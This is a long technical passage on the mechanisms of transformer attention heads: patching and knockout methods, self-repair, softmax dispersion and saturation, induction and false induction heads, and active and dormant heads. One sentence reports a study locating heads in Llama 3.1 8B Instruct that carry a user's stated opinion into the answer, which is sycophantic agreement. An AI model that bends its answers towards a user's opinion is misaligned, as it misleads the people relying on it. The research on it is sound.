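When the team used the end of the residual stream as the receiver, three heads, the name movers, stood out because patching them sharply reduced the preference for "Mary". Their average attention weight on the correct name was 0.59. The team also simulated what each head would copy if it attended fully to a name. That name was among the five most favoured tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

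The team next used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the S-inhibition heads. By repeating the procedure, they found the earlier groups of heads.

In these experiments, a change could still pass through MLPs on its way to the receiver, so "direct" means only that no other head was involved. Wang's team didn't work out what the MLPs contribute, though the model could not do the task at all when they removed every MLP after the first.

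### Attention knockout

Attention knockout stops chosen tokens from attending to certain other tokens while the head keeps running. One way is to set the attention scores for those pairs to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero after softmax. The remaining weights must still sum to 1, so they grow. In the "cat" and "sat" example from the first section, blocking attention to "cat" raises the start marker's weight from 0.844 to 0.953 and that of "sat" from 0.042 to 0.047.

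Nearly all the released weight goes to the start marker, which contributes almost nothing, so knockout here is close to deleting what the head copied from "cat". In a head without a sink, the weight would go to tokens with larger contributions, so knockout would add information as well as remove it.

Knockout can help find the routes information takes through a model. But if blocking a route has no effect, the information may have left the blocked token in an earlier layer. In Wang's circuit, early heads carry the position of the first "John" to the second "John", where the S-inhibition heads collect it. Blocking attention from the final "to" to the first "John" would leave this route open.

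### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang's team removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started to promote "Mary", and the team labelled the eight strongest as backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these had behaved much like name movers, while the others had attended to both names equally or more to "John". The negative name movers also suppressed "Mary" less after the removal, and one began to promote it.

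The name movers are the most important heads in the circuit by direct effect, but this ablation alone would make them seem almost irrelevant. Kadem and Zheng describe the general problem. If two components do the same job, both look unimportant when each is removed alone.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They removed one attention layer at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts, for example about which sport a person played. In some cases a later attention layer partly compensated for the removed one. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's preferred answer, also lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, these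 two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The team called the compensation by attention layers the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads.

Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most models. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. A fixed correction to ablation results would therefore not work.

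Much of the "repair" effect may have causes other than a mechanism for coping with damage. Rushing and Nanda attributed perhaps 30% of the effect to the division step described above. Another part comes from components that normally oppose the head. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

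Even the backup name movers may not be true backups, since Rushing and Nanda saw them copying names on more varied text when nothing had been removed. They speculate that several heads can copy names, and that the later ones copy less once an earlier one has done it. They also noticed informally that previous-token and induction heads showed no self-repair, so not every head seems to have a substitute.

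Redundancy also makes it hard to tell whether a circuit is complete. Wang's team tested the faithfulness of their 26-head circuit by mean-ablating all other heads, and the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers did about as well, so a high score doesn't prove that researchers have found every relevant head.

A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compares the two. When the team searched for the heads whose removal would separate the two most, their logit differences differed by as much as 3.09, so components outside the circuit can evidently perform much of the same function. All these tests used the original kinds of sentence, so they do not establish whether the circuit holds on changed prompts.

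### Interventions as unusual internal states

Ablation and patching can put a model into an internal state that, as Rushing and Nanda note, may be impossible to reach with any input. This can happen even when the replacement is the head's real output on another prompt. After a patch, the residual stream might contain one head's output from a sentence that repeats "Mary" and every other head's output from a sentence that repeats "John". Later layers then process a combination that perhaps no sentence would produce, so the test of the head is itself out-of-distribution.

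*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves a simple version of this. Suppose a model's normal states are two-dimensional vectors with length at most 1, including (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Combining the first number of the first vector with the second number of the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which has length 1.27 and is therefore outside the normal range, even though each number is normal individually.

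An unusual state doesn't always invalidate a test, since the unusual part may not affect later layers. But it can mislead researchers by producing a convincing result through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work in which patching part of a vector produced the expected answer through a normally dormant pathway. Researchers disagree about how often this happens.

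*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during AI training, automatically measures how far a patched output is from the component's usual outputs, relative to how much those outputs normally vary, and flags distances above 2. This threshold looks far too low for a whole head, because an ordinary output has a distance of about 8 if the outputs vary in 64 dimensions and follow the bell-shaped distribution that the library assumes. The check also examines each component separately, so it could miss a patch that combines normal outputs in an abnormal way.

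Rushing and Nanda suggest more modest precautions, such as avoiding zero ablation, holding the final divisor fixed, or patching particular paths instead of whole heads. These keep the model closer to its normal states but don't guarantee that it stays in them.

#### Injecting a vector at one token

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, deliberately created an unusual internal state in three open models. They gave each model a list of ten labelled words and, in some runs, added a vector representing a concept to the residual stream at one of the words. The model had to identify that word or answer "none". The added vector was three to six times as long as the one already there.

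The models identified the right word in 44% to 66% of these runs, against 10% for random guessing among the ten. The researchers had selected concepts that worked well in earlier trials, so the rates would probably be lower for concepts in general.

Because the text was the same with and without the injection, any change in attention came from the added vector. In each model, one or two heads in a later layer shifted attention from the final token of the prompt towards the token just after the altered word. Zou's team called them router heads and tested them by forcing their attention to the token after a different word. This led the model to name that word in 70% of trials for Llama 3.1 8B and 36% for Gemma 3 12B.

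The team also patched groups of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, which influenced whether the model reported any word at all. They selected a separate group for each direction of patching. In Gemma, giving one group its outputs from an injected run raised reports of an altered word in normal runs from 12% to 63%. Giving the other group its normal outputs in injected runs raised "none" answers from 24% to 81%. The two groups shared only 18 heads, so these results don't show that the same heads are both sufficient and necessary for reporting a word.

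Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on Gemma's answers, which indicated an altered word about as rarely as in normal runs and never identified the right one. The effect therefore depended on the added vector's direction as well as its length. In ablation and patching, too, two replacement values equally far from a head's normal output might affect later heads very differently, so the size of a disturbance is a poor guide to whether a test is safe.

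## What the softmax formula predicts for unfamiliar inputs

Training fixes a head's matrices, and the softmax formula that turns scores into weights never changes, so some of what a head can do on unfamiliar text follows from algebra alone. The formula allows two opposite failures, which researchers call dispersion and saturation. In dispersion, a head may spread its attention so thinly over a long text that no token gets much. In saturation, some scores are unusually large, and the head may put nearly all its attention on one token, even an irrelevant one.

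### Dispersion

Suppose one token's score exceeds the scores of all n − 1 others by the same gap, D. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the favoured token's weight is

weight = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−D))

With a gap of 5, each competitor gets e^(−5), or about 0.0067, times the favoured token's weight. That is tiny, but 99 competitors together get 0.67 times its weight and 9,999 get 67 times. Solving the formula for D shows how large the gap must be to hold a weight w:

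D = log(n − 1) + log(w / (1 − w))

| Tokens | Weight with a gap of 5 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 14.2 |

The gap has to grow with the logarithm of the length, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase.

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) proved that a head cannot stay focused on a few tokens as the input grows indefinitely if its scores stay within fixed limits. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, every weight in an input of n tokens lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n, so all the weights shrink towards zero as n grows. They also showed that scores do stay within fixed limits in transformers with a finite vocabulary whose heads attend to the whole text, because these models start from a limited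 set of vectors and their layers cannot move them outside a bounded region.

The theorem doesn't specify the input length at which dispersion starts to matter. When Veličković's team ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through two of Google's open Gemma models, the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. With a difference of 5.7, no token among 4,000 can receive more than about 7% of the attention. But the widest difference in the larger model was 32.7, which would let one token receive half the attention even among more than 100 trillion others. Dispersion therefore already limits some heads at ordinary lengths but is only a theoretical concern for others.

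To see the effect on a task, the team trained a small model with one attention head to report a feature of the largest item in a list. Training lists had at most 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6% on lists of 16 items, 89.7% on 128, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384. The head attended sharply to the largest item in short lists, but its attention spread out as the lists grew.

### Dispersion in language models

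In a real model, a longer text can change the scores as well as the number of competitors. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to find which of 256 documents in its prompt answers a query. On web-search questions, its accuracy fell from 95.8% with 500 documents to 0.2% with 10,000.

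Six heads in one layer helped to find the right document. That document's typical share of their attention fell from 0.82 to 0.0018, which cut its odds against the rest of the collection by a factor of about 2,800. If the scores had stayed the same, a collection 20 times larger would have cut the odds by a factor of 20. The remaining factor of 140 arose because the right document's score fell relative to the others, so the simple formula explains only part of the drop.

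As the attention spread, the layer's output shrank by only 36%, but the share that came from the right document fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Most of what replaced it came from the wrong documents, so later layers received a signal that was still fairly large but carried the wrong information.

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, found a drop in attention closer to what length alone predicts. They asked Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, to find the one faulty entry in a bank's transaction log. As the log grew from 512 to 9,560 tokens, average attention to the faulty entry fell from 0.46 to 0.04, and accuracy fell from 36% to 1%. Based on those averages, the ratio of attention on the faulty entry to attention on the rest of the text fell about 20-fold, while the text grew about 19-fold. The match may be partly luck, since the averages cover every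 head in the model, including those with no role in the task.

### Saturation

A score depends on both the lengths and the directions of the query and key vectors. Doubling the length of a query doubles all its scores and the gaps between them. A longer key changes its token's score for every query, and *QUEST* (2026) describes how this draws attention to that token. An input that produces unusually long vectors can therefore sharpen attention even if its content is no more relevant.

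*SSA* (Naim, Bhar and colleagues, 2025) studied this failure in small transformers that receive numbers directly, so the vector for 70 is 70 times as long as the vector for 1. In one task, the model judged whether every number in a list was positive, or whether at least one was. In another, it predicted the next output of a linear function, such as f(x) = 2x + 1, from examples. The training numbers came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so nearly all lay between −3 and 3.

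A single large number could make the model fail the first task. When a list contained 70, almost all the attention weight went to that number, and the model classified every number as positive although some were not. The model still made no errors when it had to give the sign of a large number shown alone. Models without MLPs failed in the same way, so the team traced the problem to attention.

With a gap of about 4, the softmax formula guarantees a top weight of about 0.93 for 5 tokens but only 0.58 for 40. Naim and colleagues suggest that such a gap brings the top weight close to 1, which is true only for very short lists. The number 70 presumably created a much larger gap.

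Language models probably show less of this, because they normally read "70" as text and many of them rescale vectors to a standard length before computing queries and keys. When Naim's team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the first task, it handled large numbers but still failed on lists longer than those in its training.

#### A gentler scoring function

Naim's team proposed Scaled Signed Averaging (SSA), which replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly. A score s becomes (1 + b|s|)^p if it is positive and (1 + b|s|)^(−p) if it is negative. Dividing each result by the sum of all the results gives the weights, and training can adjust b and p. The table shows the weight of the higher-scoring of two tokens when b = 1 and p = 2.

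| Scores | Softmax weight | SSA weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.731 | 0.692 |
| 10 and 5 | 0.993 | 0.771 |
| 100 and 50 | 1.000 | 0.797 |

Multiplying both scores by a large number makes softmax give the second token almost no weight, while SSA still gives it about a fifth. On the "every" task, models with SSA made fewer errors across a wider range of number sizes and list lengths. They still did poorly on the linear task when both the inputs and the functions were far from the training data.

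The team also trained two language models with 114 million parameters that differed only in the scoring function. SSA lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 21.86 to 19.73 on web text and from 24.58 to 22.07 on Wikipedia. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rose from 29% to 54%, a surprisingly large gain for a 10% fall in perplexity. The softmax model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so a weak baseline may explain some of the gain.

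SSA should make dispersion worse, other things being equal. With b = 1 and p = 2, a token with a score of 5 among 99 tokens with scores of 0 gets a weight of 0.27, compared with 0.60 under softmax. A trained model could compensate with larger scores, but they would have to be much larger to keep the same weight in a long text.

### How sensitive one weight is

Suppose a token has weight a and some change to the input adds d to its score, leaving the other scores alone. Its new weight is

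new weight = a·e^d / (1 − a + a·e^d)

If an attention weight starts at a = 0.1 and its score rises by d = 3, the weight rises to about 0.69. A change of 3 is about half the average difference between the highest and lowest scores in the Gemma heads, so it is not extreme.

Raising a token's score by 3 relative to the others multiplies its odds against them by e³, or about 20, whatever its starting weight. This takes a weight of 0.001 to only 0.02, and one of 0.99 to 0.9995. Equal changes in score can therefore change the weight a lot in one head and barely in another, so comparing odds is often fairer than comparing raw weights.

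### Proposed remedies

Most remedies for dispersion sharpen attention as the text grows. Veličković's team used an adaptive temperature. When a head's attention was too spread out, they divided its scores by a number below 1, which widens the gaps between them. Without retraining, this raised accuracy at finding the largest item from 53.8% to 57.7% on lists of 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% on lists of 16,384. The gains were statistically significant but small, and the team calls the method ad hoc.

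Another approach multiplies every score by s log n, where s is a learned number. If the right token's score is higher than the others by D before this scaling, its weight becomes roughly 1 / (1 + n^(1 − sD)), which doesn't shrink as the input gets longer if sD is greater than 1. In Gollapudi and colleagues' test with 10,000 documents, a model trained with this scaling reached about 17% accuracy, up from 0.2%. Letting later layers attend only to the 256 most promising documents gave 18.8%, close to the 20.2% of a conventional search model.

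Bansal and colleagues briefly trained the model on its input text, changing only the matrices that produce queries. On the longest transaction logs, this raised average attention to the faulty entry from 0.04 to 0.25 and accuracy from 1% to 8.4%, but on the shortest logs it lowered accuracy from 36% to 28%.

Sparse alternatives to softmax give some tokens a weight of exactly zero. The simplest one, sparsemax, subtracts a threshold from every token's score and replaces negative results with zero. The threshold is chosen so that the weights sum to 1. A token whose score is at least 1 higher than every other token's gets all the attention, whether there are 99 other tokens or 9,999.

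*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) tests entmax, a family of functions that includes sparsemax, and also a version of entmax whose sharpness adapts to the text and its length. The table shows the percentage of answers that small models got exactly right on inputs longer than those in training.

| Task and length relative to training | Softmax | Softmax with log n scaling | Fixed entmax | Adaptive entmax |
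|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up stored items, 64× | 97.8 | 98.3 | 92.7 | 99.6 |
| Looking up stored items, 1,024× | 3.0 | 26.7 | 9.3 | 95.3 |
| Copying, 16× | 99.4 | 99.6 | 0.2 | 99.4 |
| Reversing a sequence, 4× | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.5 | 96.4 |
| Sorting, 8× | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The adaptive version also helped in language models with 420 million parameters, trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. With it, the models found a simple hidden item in 97.4% of texts eight times that length, compared with 0.8% with softmax. Fixed sparsity was much less reliable, and it ruined copying. However, alternatives to softmax need their own specialised code to run fast, as *TabICLv2* (2026) points out.

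Sharper attention does not fix saturation. On Naim's linear task, with functions drawn from a range ten times wider than in training, the average squared error was 45 with softmax, 78 with sparsemax and 82 with entmax. A head must ignore nearly all tokens to look up an item but use many at once to work out a function from examples, so no single degree of sharpness suits both tasks.

Even for one task, the right amount of sharpening depends on how many competitors have scores close to the top. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) uses this dependence to explain why earlier work recommended conflicting rules, from the square root of log n to the square of log n. Below a critical amount of sharpening, the leading tokens get similar weights, and above it attention concentrates on very few tokens.

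### Which token wins

All these results concern how sharp a head's attention can be for a given set of scores. They do not predict which token will have the highest score, because that depends on the vectors earlier layers produce.

More competing tokens also make it more likely that an irrelevant one scores highest, an effect that *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) analyses. Suppose the scores of irrelevant tokens are drawn at random from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 is about 3.9 above it. A relevant token that scores 3 above the mean would usually score highest in a text with 100 irrelevant tokens, but almost never in one with 10,000.

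Sharpening attention gives more weight to whichever token scores highest, so it makes errors worse when that token is the wrong one. Veličković and colleagues warn that a temperature of zero, which puts all the weight on the top score, would lower accuracy for this reason. In Gollapudi's model with 5,000 documents, at least one head in the layer ranked the right document first for 33% of queries, but ranking by the heads' combined scores succeeded for only 6%. Sharpening every head would have amplified the many heads that preferred a wrong document along with those that preferred the right one.

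## Induction heads on unfamiliar rules and misleading examples

An induction head could in principle continue any repeated sequence, however strange, because matching and copying do not depend on which tokens are involved. But a trained head may have learned a narrower rule that gives the same answers on the training data, such as copying from a fixed position. Even a head that matches and copies perfectly will promote a wrong answer if the text it copies from is wrong.

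### Learning to copy in a small model

In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) trained a transformer with two single-head attention layers and no MLPs. Each 64-token training sequence contained a segment of 10 to 19 tokens that occurred twice, surrounded by random tokens. Some tokens were much more common than others. In the out-of-distribution test, all tokens were equally common and the repeated segment was 25 tokens long.

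At first the model learned only which tokens were common. This reduced its errors on familiar sequences but not on the shifted ones. Around training step 2,000, its accuracy rose abruptly on both. A one-layer model never got past learning which tokens were common.

The weights changed at the same point in training. An induction head finds its target only if its QK circuit reads what the previous-token head's OV circuit writes. Song's team measured how closely the ten main directions the previous-token head writes in aligned with the ten main directions the induction head reads. The match was little better than random before the jump and very close after it. By then the previous-token head attended to the previous token even in random text, and the induction head matched identical tokens. Neither behavior depends on how common a token is or how long the repeated segment is, which explains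 why copying generalized to the test.

Models learned the general rule only when the training data was varied enough. When the repeated segments came from a fixed pool of fewer than about 740 segments, models memorised them and failed to learn the rule within 20,000 steps.

### Shortcuts based on position

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song et al., 2025) studies a case where two rules fit the training data perfectly. A trigger token T appears twice, and the model must repeat the token that followed it the first time. In training, the same number of filler tokens comes before each trigger. The dots below are fillers, and x is the answer.

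| Sequence | Position of x | Position of second T | Token copied by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: · · · T x · · · T | 5 | 9 | position 5, correct |
| New: · T x · · · · · T | 3 | 9 | position 5, wrong |

An induction head gets both sequences right, while a head that has learned "from position 9, copy position 5" gets only the first right. Both heads would have the same accuracy on the training data.

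Training strengthens both rules at once. Only sequences with three fillers strengthen the link from position 9 to position 5, whereas sequences of every length strengthen the link to whatever followed the trigger. Varied lengths therefore favour induction. Kawata and colleagues measured the variety with a ratio, where q(ℓ) is the share of training sequences with ℓ fillers before each trigger:

R = max [q(ℓ)/ℓ] / Σ [q(ℓ)/ℓ]

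The team proved that their model learns induction when R is below one threshold and fails on some new sequences when R is above another. Both thresholds are roughly inversely proportional to the number of possible trigger tokens, because the model has to learn the content link separately for each trigger. R is 1 if ℓ is always 3, 0.27 if ℓ is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 8, and 0.20 if the range is 13 to 18, so longer sequences help even when the number of different lengths stays the same.

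The proof covers a one-layer model that receives each token's predecessor as part of its input and is trained for only one step per matrix. A three-layer model with ordinary training showed the same change from shortcut to induction, though less sharply.

These two experiments suggest that variety in the training data helps only if it prevents the shortcut a model could otherwise take. In the first, the repeated segments already appeared at varying positions, so the risk was that the model would memorise their content. In the second, the content was random, and the risk was that the model would memorise positions.

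How a model encodes position also affects its performance on induction tasks. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) trained two-layer models on an induction task and tested them on longer sequences. Their scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.84 depending on the encoding. The paper attributes low scores to absolute position encodings, which make it hard to form a reliable previous-token head.

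Pretrained models can also copy by position. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) reports that this is the main way small language models read off the final answer after working through an arithmetic problem. Of the 20 heads that mattered most for this copying, 7 were also among the top 20 induction heads in a Gemma model and 5 in a Llama model. In a Qwen model only 2 were, which is close to chance. A head with a high induction score may therefore also take part in a positional shortcut.

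### Hidden rules in pretrained models

Song and colleagues next removed induction heads from large pretrained models. They tested the models on the indirect-object task and on a task of assigning words such as "football" to categories. Each task had an ordinary version and one with arbitrary symbols in place of the names or categories. Removing the 50 heads with the highest induction scores lowered accuracy only slightly on the ordinary versions. On the symbol versions, it lowered accuracy much more than removing 50 random heads did.

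The team suggests that models answer ordinary prompts from memorised facts. This is plausible for "football is a sport", but a model cannot use memorised facts to work out which of two people received a book. On that task, other heads, such as those that detect duplicate names, may have made up for the missing ones.

They also tested the models on school mathematics problems, which the models solved step by step. In the symbol version, built from 12 templates, strings such as "$#" replaced names and objects. The table gives Llama 3 70B's accuracy in percent.

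| Heads removed | Ordinary problems: induction heads | Ordinary problems: random heads | Symbol problems: induction heads | Symbol problems: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 89 | 96 | 96 |
| 100 | 92 | 90 | 95 | 97 |
| 150 | 86 | 89 | 61 | 98 |
| 200 | 60 | 88 | 40 | 97 |
| 250 | 51 | 87 | 51 | 94 |

Accuracy fell first on the symbol problems, which fits the idea that unfamiliar text makes a model rely more on induction. But accuracy on ordinary problems eventually fell just as much, perhaps because step-by-step working requires a model to copy its earlier results. The older Llama 2 70B lost accuracy on both versions as soon as the team removed 50 heads.

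### Carrying a function instead of a token

In the prompt "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", each answer is one more than the true sum, so the next answer should be 7. No head can copy it because 7 has not appeared. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave prompts like this to six models. In this first test, they kept the correct answer out of the examples. All six models could do the task to some extent and improved with more examples. With eight examples, Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect.

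Using path patching on Gemma 2 9B, the team found three groups of heads:

1. Previous-token heads work at the answer in each example. At the "3" in "1+1=3", they attend to the equals sign just before it, where the model has apparently already prepared the answer "2". The team's hypothesis is that they record the mismatch.
2. Function induction heads work at the final equals sign. They attend to the answers in the earlier examples and write "add one" to the residual stream.
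3. Consolidation heads, in the last two layers, attend mainly to the current token and the start marker. They seem to combine the results into a final answer.

The first two groups are connected like an ordinary induction circuit, but they carry forward the difference between the expected answer and the one shown. To test this, Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with their outputs on normal addition prompts. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect.

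Several heads each contribute part of the function. For an input x, one head promotes x + 1, another suppresses x, and a third promotes all digits larger than x. When the team added the outputs of nine such heads to a prompt like "2=2, 3=", their combined effect was to add one.

The same six heads mattered when the rule was to add two, shift the letter of a multiple-choice answer, encode letters with a Caesar cipher, or add in base 8. The model kept some accuracy without them on the multiple-choice and cipher tasks, so other heads must contribute. All these tasks involve shifting a number or letter, and the team does not claim that the mechanism extends to every kind of function.

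Base-8 addition also shows how a reused rule can fall short, because Gemma had learned to shift some answers away from the base-10 sum without learning exactly when to do it. Some sums look the same in both bases (60 + 16 = 76), but others don't (in base 8, 25 + 16 = 43 and 13 + 35 = 50). Gemma correctly kept the base-10 answer in 93% of the cases that needed no change. It made the right correction in only 14% of cases like 25 + 16 and 16% of cases like 13 + 35.

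### False induction heads

In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt gave models examples with systematically wrong labels. In their toy dataset, every vegetable might be labeled "sport", so the model sees "tomato: sport" and "garlic: sport" and then has to label "beet".

Researchers converted the residual stream into a prediction after each layer. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, correct and incorrect examples in the prompt led to similar accuracy up to about layer 13. In later layers, accuracy fell when the examples were wrong. Across 14 text classification datasets, GPT-J scored 37.4% with wrong labels. Switching off all attention heads after layer 16 raised this to 47.6%, while switching off the late MLPs raised it only to 38.0%. In the larger GPT-NeoX, switching off the late heads slightly lowered the score.

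Halawi and colleagues defined a false induction head by three properties. It attends to labels in earlier examples, prefers labels of examples from the same class as the current input, and makes those labels more likely. They scored the first two properties together:

score = attention to same-class labels − attention to other labels / (number of labels − 1)

With three possible labels, if a head at "beet" gives 0.5 of its attention to the labels of vegetables and a total of 0.1 to all other labels, its score is 0.5 − 0.1/2 = 0.45.

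Removing GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads reduced the gap between its accuracy with correct examples and with incorrect ones by 38.9% on average, and barely lowered accuracy when the examples were correct. Although the heads were chosen using only the toy dataset, their effect carried over to real tasks. When only half the labels were wrong, however, the average reduction was 15%, and on some datasets the gap grew. The five heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right label's, compared with a difference of about zero for random heads.

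These heads are working normally. They find similar examples and promote their labels, which makes learning from correct examples possible. Ye and colleagues point out that off-by-one addition has the same structure: the model prepares the usual answer, then changes it to fit the examples. Researchers count 7 as correct for "3+3=" and "sport" as incorrect for "beet" because they assume different intentions behind the prompts. Switching off such heads to make a model more truthful could therefore also make it worse at ciphers and other tasks with unusual rules.

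### Later tests of misleading examples

Later evidence supports the decline in late layers more strongly than the explanation based on a few copying heads. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found the decline on all its tasks and reduced the harm from bad examples by stopping the computation early.

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models of up to 8 billion parameters eight examples that all had the same label, such as "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples used both labels. Llama 3.2 1B favoured the right answer almost every time in its middle layers but never by layer 14. Its accuracy also fell to 49% with balanced examples, so misleading labels explain only part of the decline.

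In Pythia-1B, replacing the outputs of four heads with their outputs from a balanced prompt recovered 88% of the lost probability of the right answer. Setting the outputs of the heads with the largest direct effects to zero helped in GPT-J but not in Pythia-1B. Liu suspects that other heads compensate.

Liu also used five different nonsense words as labels. The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog", which Liu takes as evidence against copying from a single target. Heads that copy from several labels at once could still produce this result. The low probability of "dog" is also only weak evidence that the nonsense labels suppressed it. In a related four-label test, the right answer got no more than 0.2% even without examples.

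*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) offers a possible explanation for why induction heads can both help and harm. It distinguishes heads that make the set of possible labels more likely from heads that favour the correct label within that set. In Llama 3 8B, removing the top 3% of the first kind cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing heads of the second kind lowered accuracy by about 30% but left most answers within the set. Induction heads overlapped mainly with the first kind. On this account, they make the labels in the examples more likely, whether or not those labels are right. The heads in GPT-J were more selective because the researchers had chosen them for attending to labels from the matching class.

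Copying also matters less when no example has the label that the new input needs. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) found that removing induction heads usually hurt performance more than removing previous-token heads, but in this case removing previous-token heads hurt more.

Other heads can mislead a model without copying tokens. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* identified ten heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that carry a user's stated opinion towards the answer. None qualified as an induction head, and they did so even when the opinion shared no words with the answer.

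### From small models to large ones

With small models, researchers can control the training data, so they know exactly which inputs are new, and they can trace a whole mechanism. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) traces one in a four-layer model that combines colour codes and rearrangement rules from its prompt. The model solved 98% of 2,000 new combinations. The team followed the information from head to head and changed the model's answers predictably by editing that information.

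Work on smaller models can suggest what to look for in larger ones. Song's team also found matching write and read directions in pretrained models. Swapping QK circuits among the main induction heads slightly reduced the probability of correct copying, while replacing them with QK circuits from random heads reduced it sharply.

Larger models also have more ways to do the same job. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) examined how changes to training affected induction scores in two Pythia models. Most heads' scores moved in the same direction in the 14-million-parameter model, but in the 160-million-parameter model some rose as others fell.

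Heads in large models also do not always match text as literally as the artificial tasks assume. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* compared the earlier occurrence that copying heads attended to in an off-the-shelf model with 1,024 heads with the one preceded by the longest identical run of text. The two occurrences were the same only about half the time, so the heads were also using something about the content that an exact match misses.

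Having many induction heads does not guarantee good copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, yet these models copied random text less well as the distance between the original and the repeat grew. Models with a separate copying component had only four induction heads but copied almost perfectly at every length tested.

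## Observed shifts on unusual but harmless text

Much unusual text is harmless, such as a misspelled word, one word typed over and over, or computer code where a model usually sees prose. Researchers have measured how attention heads respond to several such cases. The evidence is strongest for changes of subject matter and repeated words, because researchers studied these by altering the model as well as observing it. The evidence is much weaker for misspellings and ungrammatical sentences.

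### Active and dormant heads

In Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, head 25 in layer 16 behaves differently on code and prose. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) compared its attention patterns on three random samples from GitHub and three from Wikipedia. The head put most of its weight on the first token in the Wikipedia samples but not in the GitHub samples. When they set the head's value vectors to zero, the model's predictions became much worse on GitHub text and hardly changed on Wikipedia text.

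Guo's team calls a head active when it adds a lot to the residual stream and dormant when it adds very little. The same head can be active or dormant depending on the text, so a large shift in attention between two kinds of input does not show that anything has gone wrong.

The team also reproduced the behaviour in a model small enough to analyse fully, with one attention head and one MLP. Each training sequence began with a start marker. After most characters, the next one was chosen according to how often it follows that character in Shakespeare. After three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character was a copy of the one before the trigger, so "ht" was followed by another "h".

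The MLP predicted ordinary characters and the head did the copying. At a trigger, the head attended to the preceding character. Elsewhere it usually attended to the start marker, whose value vector was very short. Removing the head ruined the copying but left the ordinary predictions intact. When the MLP was removed instead, the ordinary predictions became almost random, while copying remained much better than chance.

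Guo and colleagues attribute the sink to two effects of training that reinforce each other. When the head has nothing to copy, any weight on ordinary characters adds unwanted material to the residual stream, so training raises the start marker's score. As the marker receives more weight, its value vector matters more, so training shrinks that vector. Weight on the marker then adds even less unwanted material, which strengthens the first effect.

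For a simplified version of the model, the team proved that if the marker's value vector stays small and constant, its score grows with training time t roughly as

score ≈ ½ log t

Each further rise of 1 in the score therefore takes about 7.4 times as much training. In the original small model, the score also kept rising long after the prediction errors had nearly reached their minimum. When the team replaced softmax with a function that allows every weight to be zero, the model learned the task without forming a sink.

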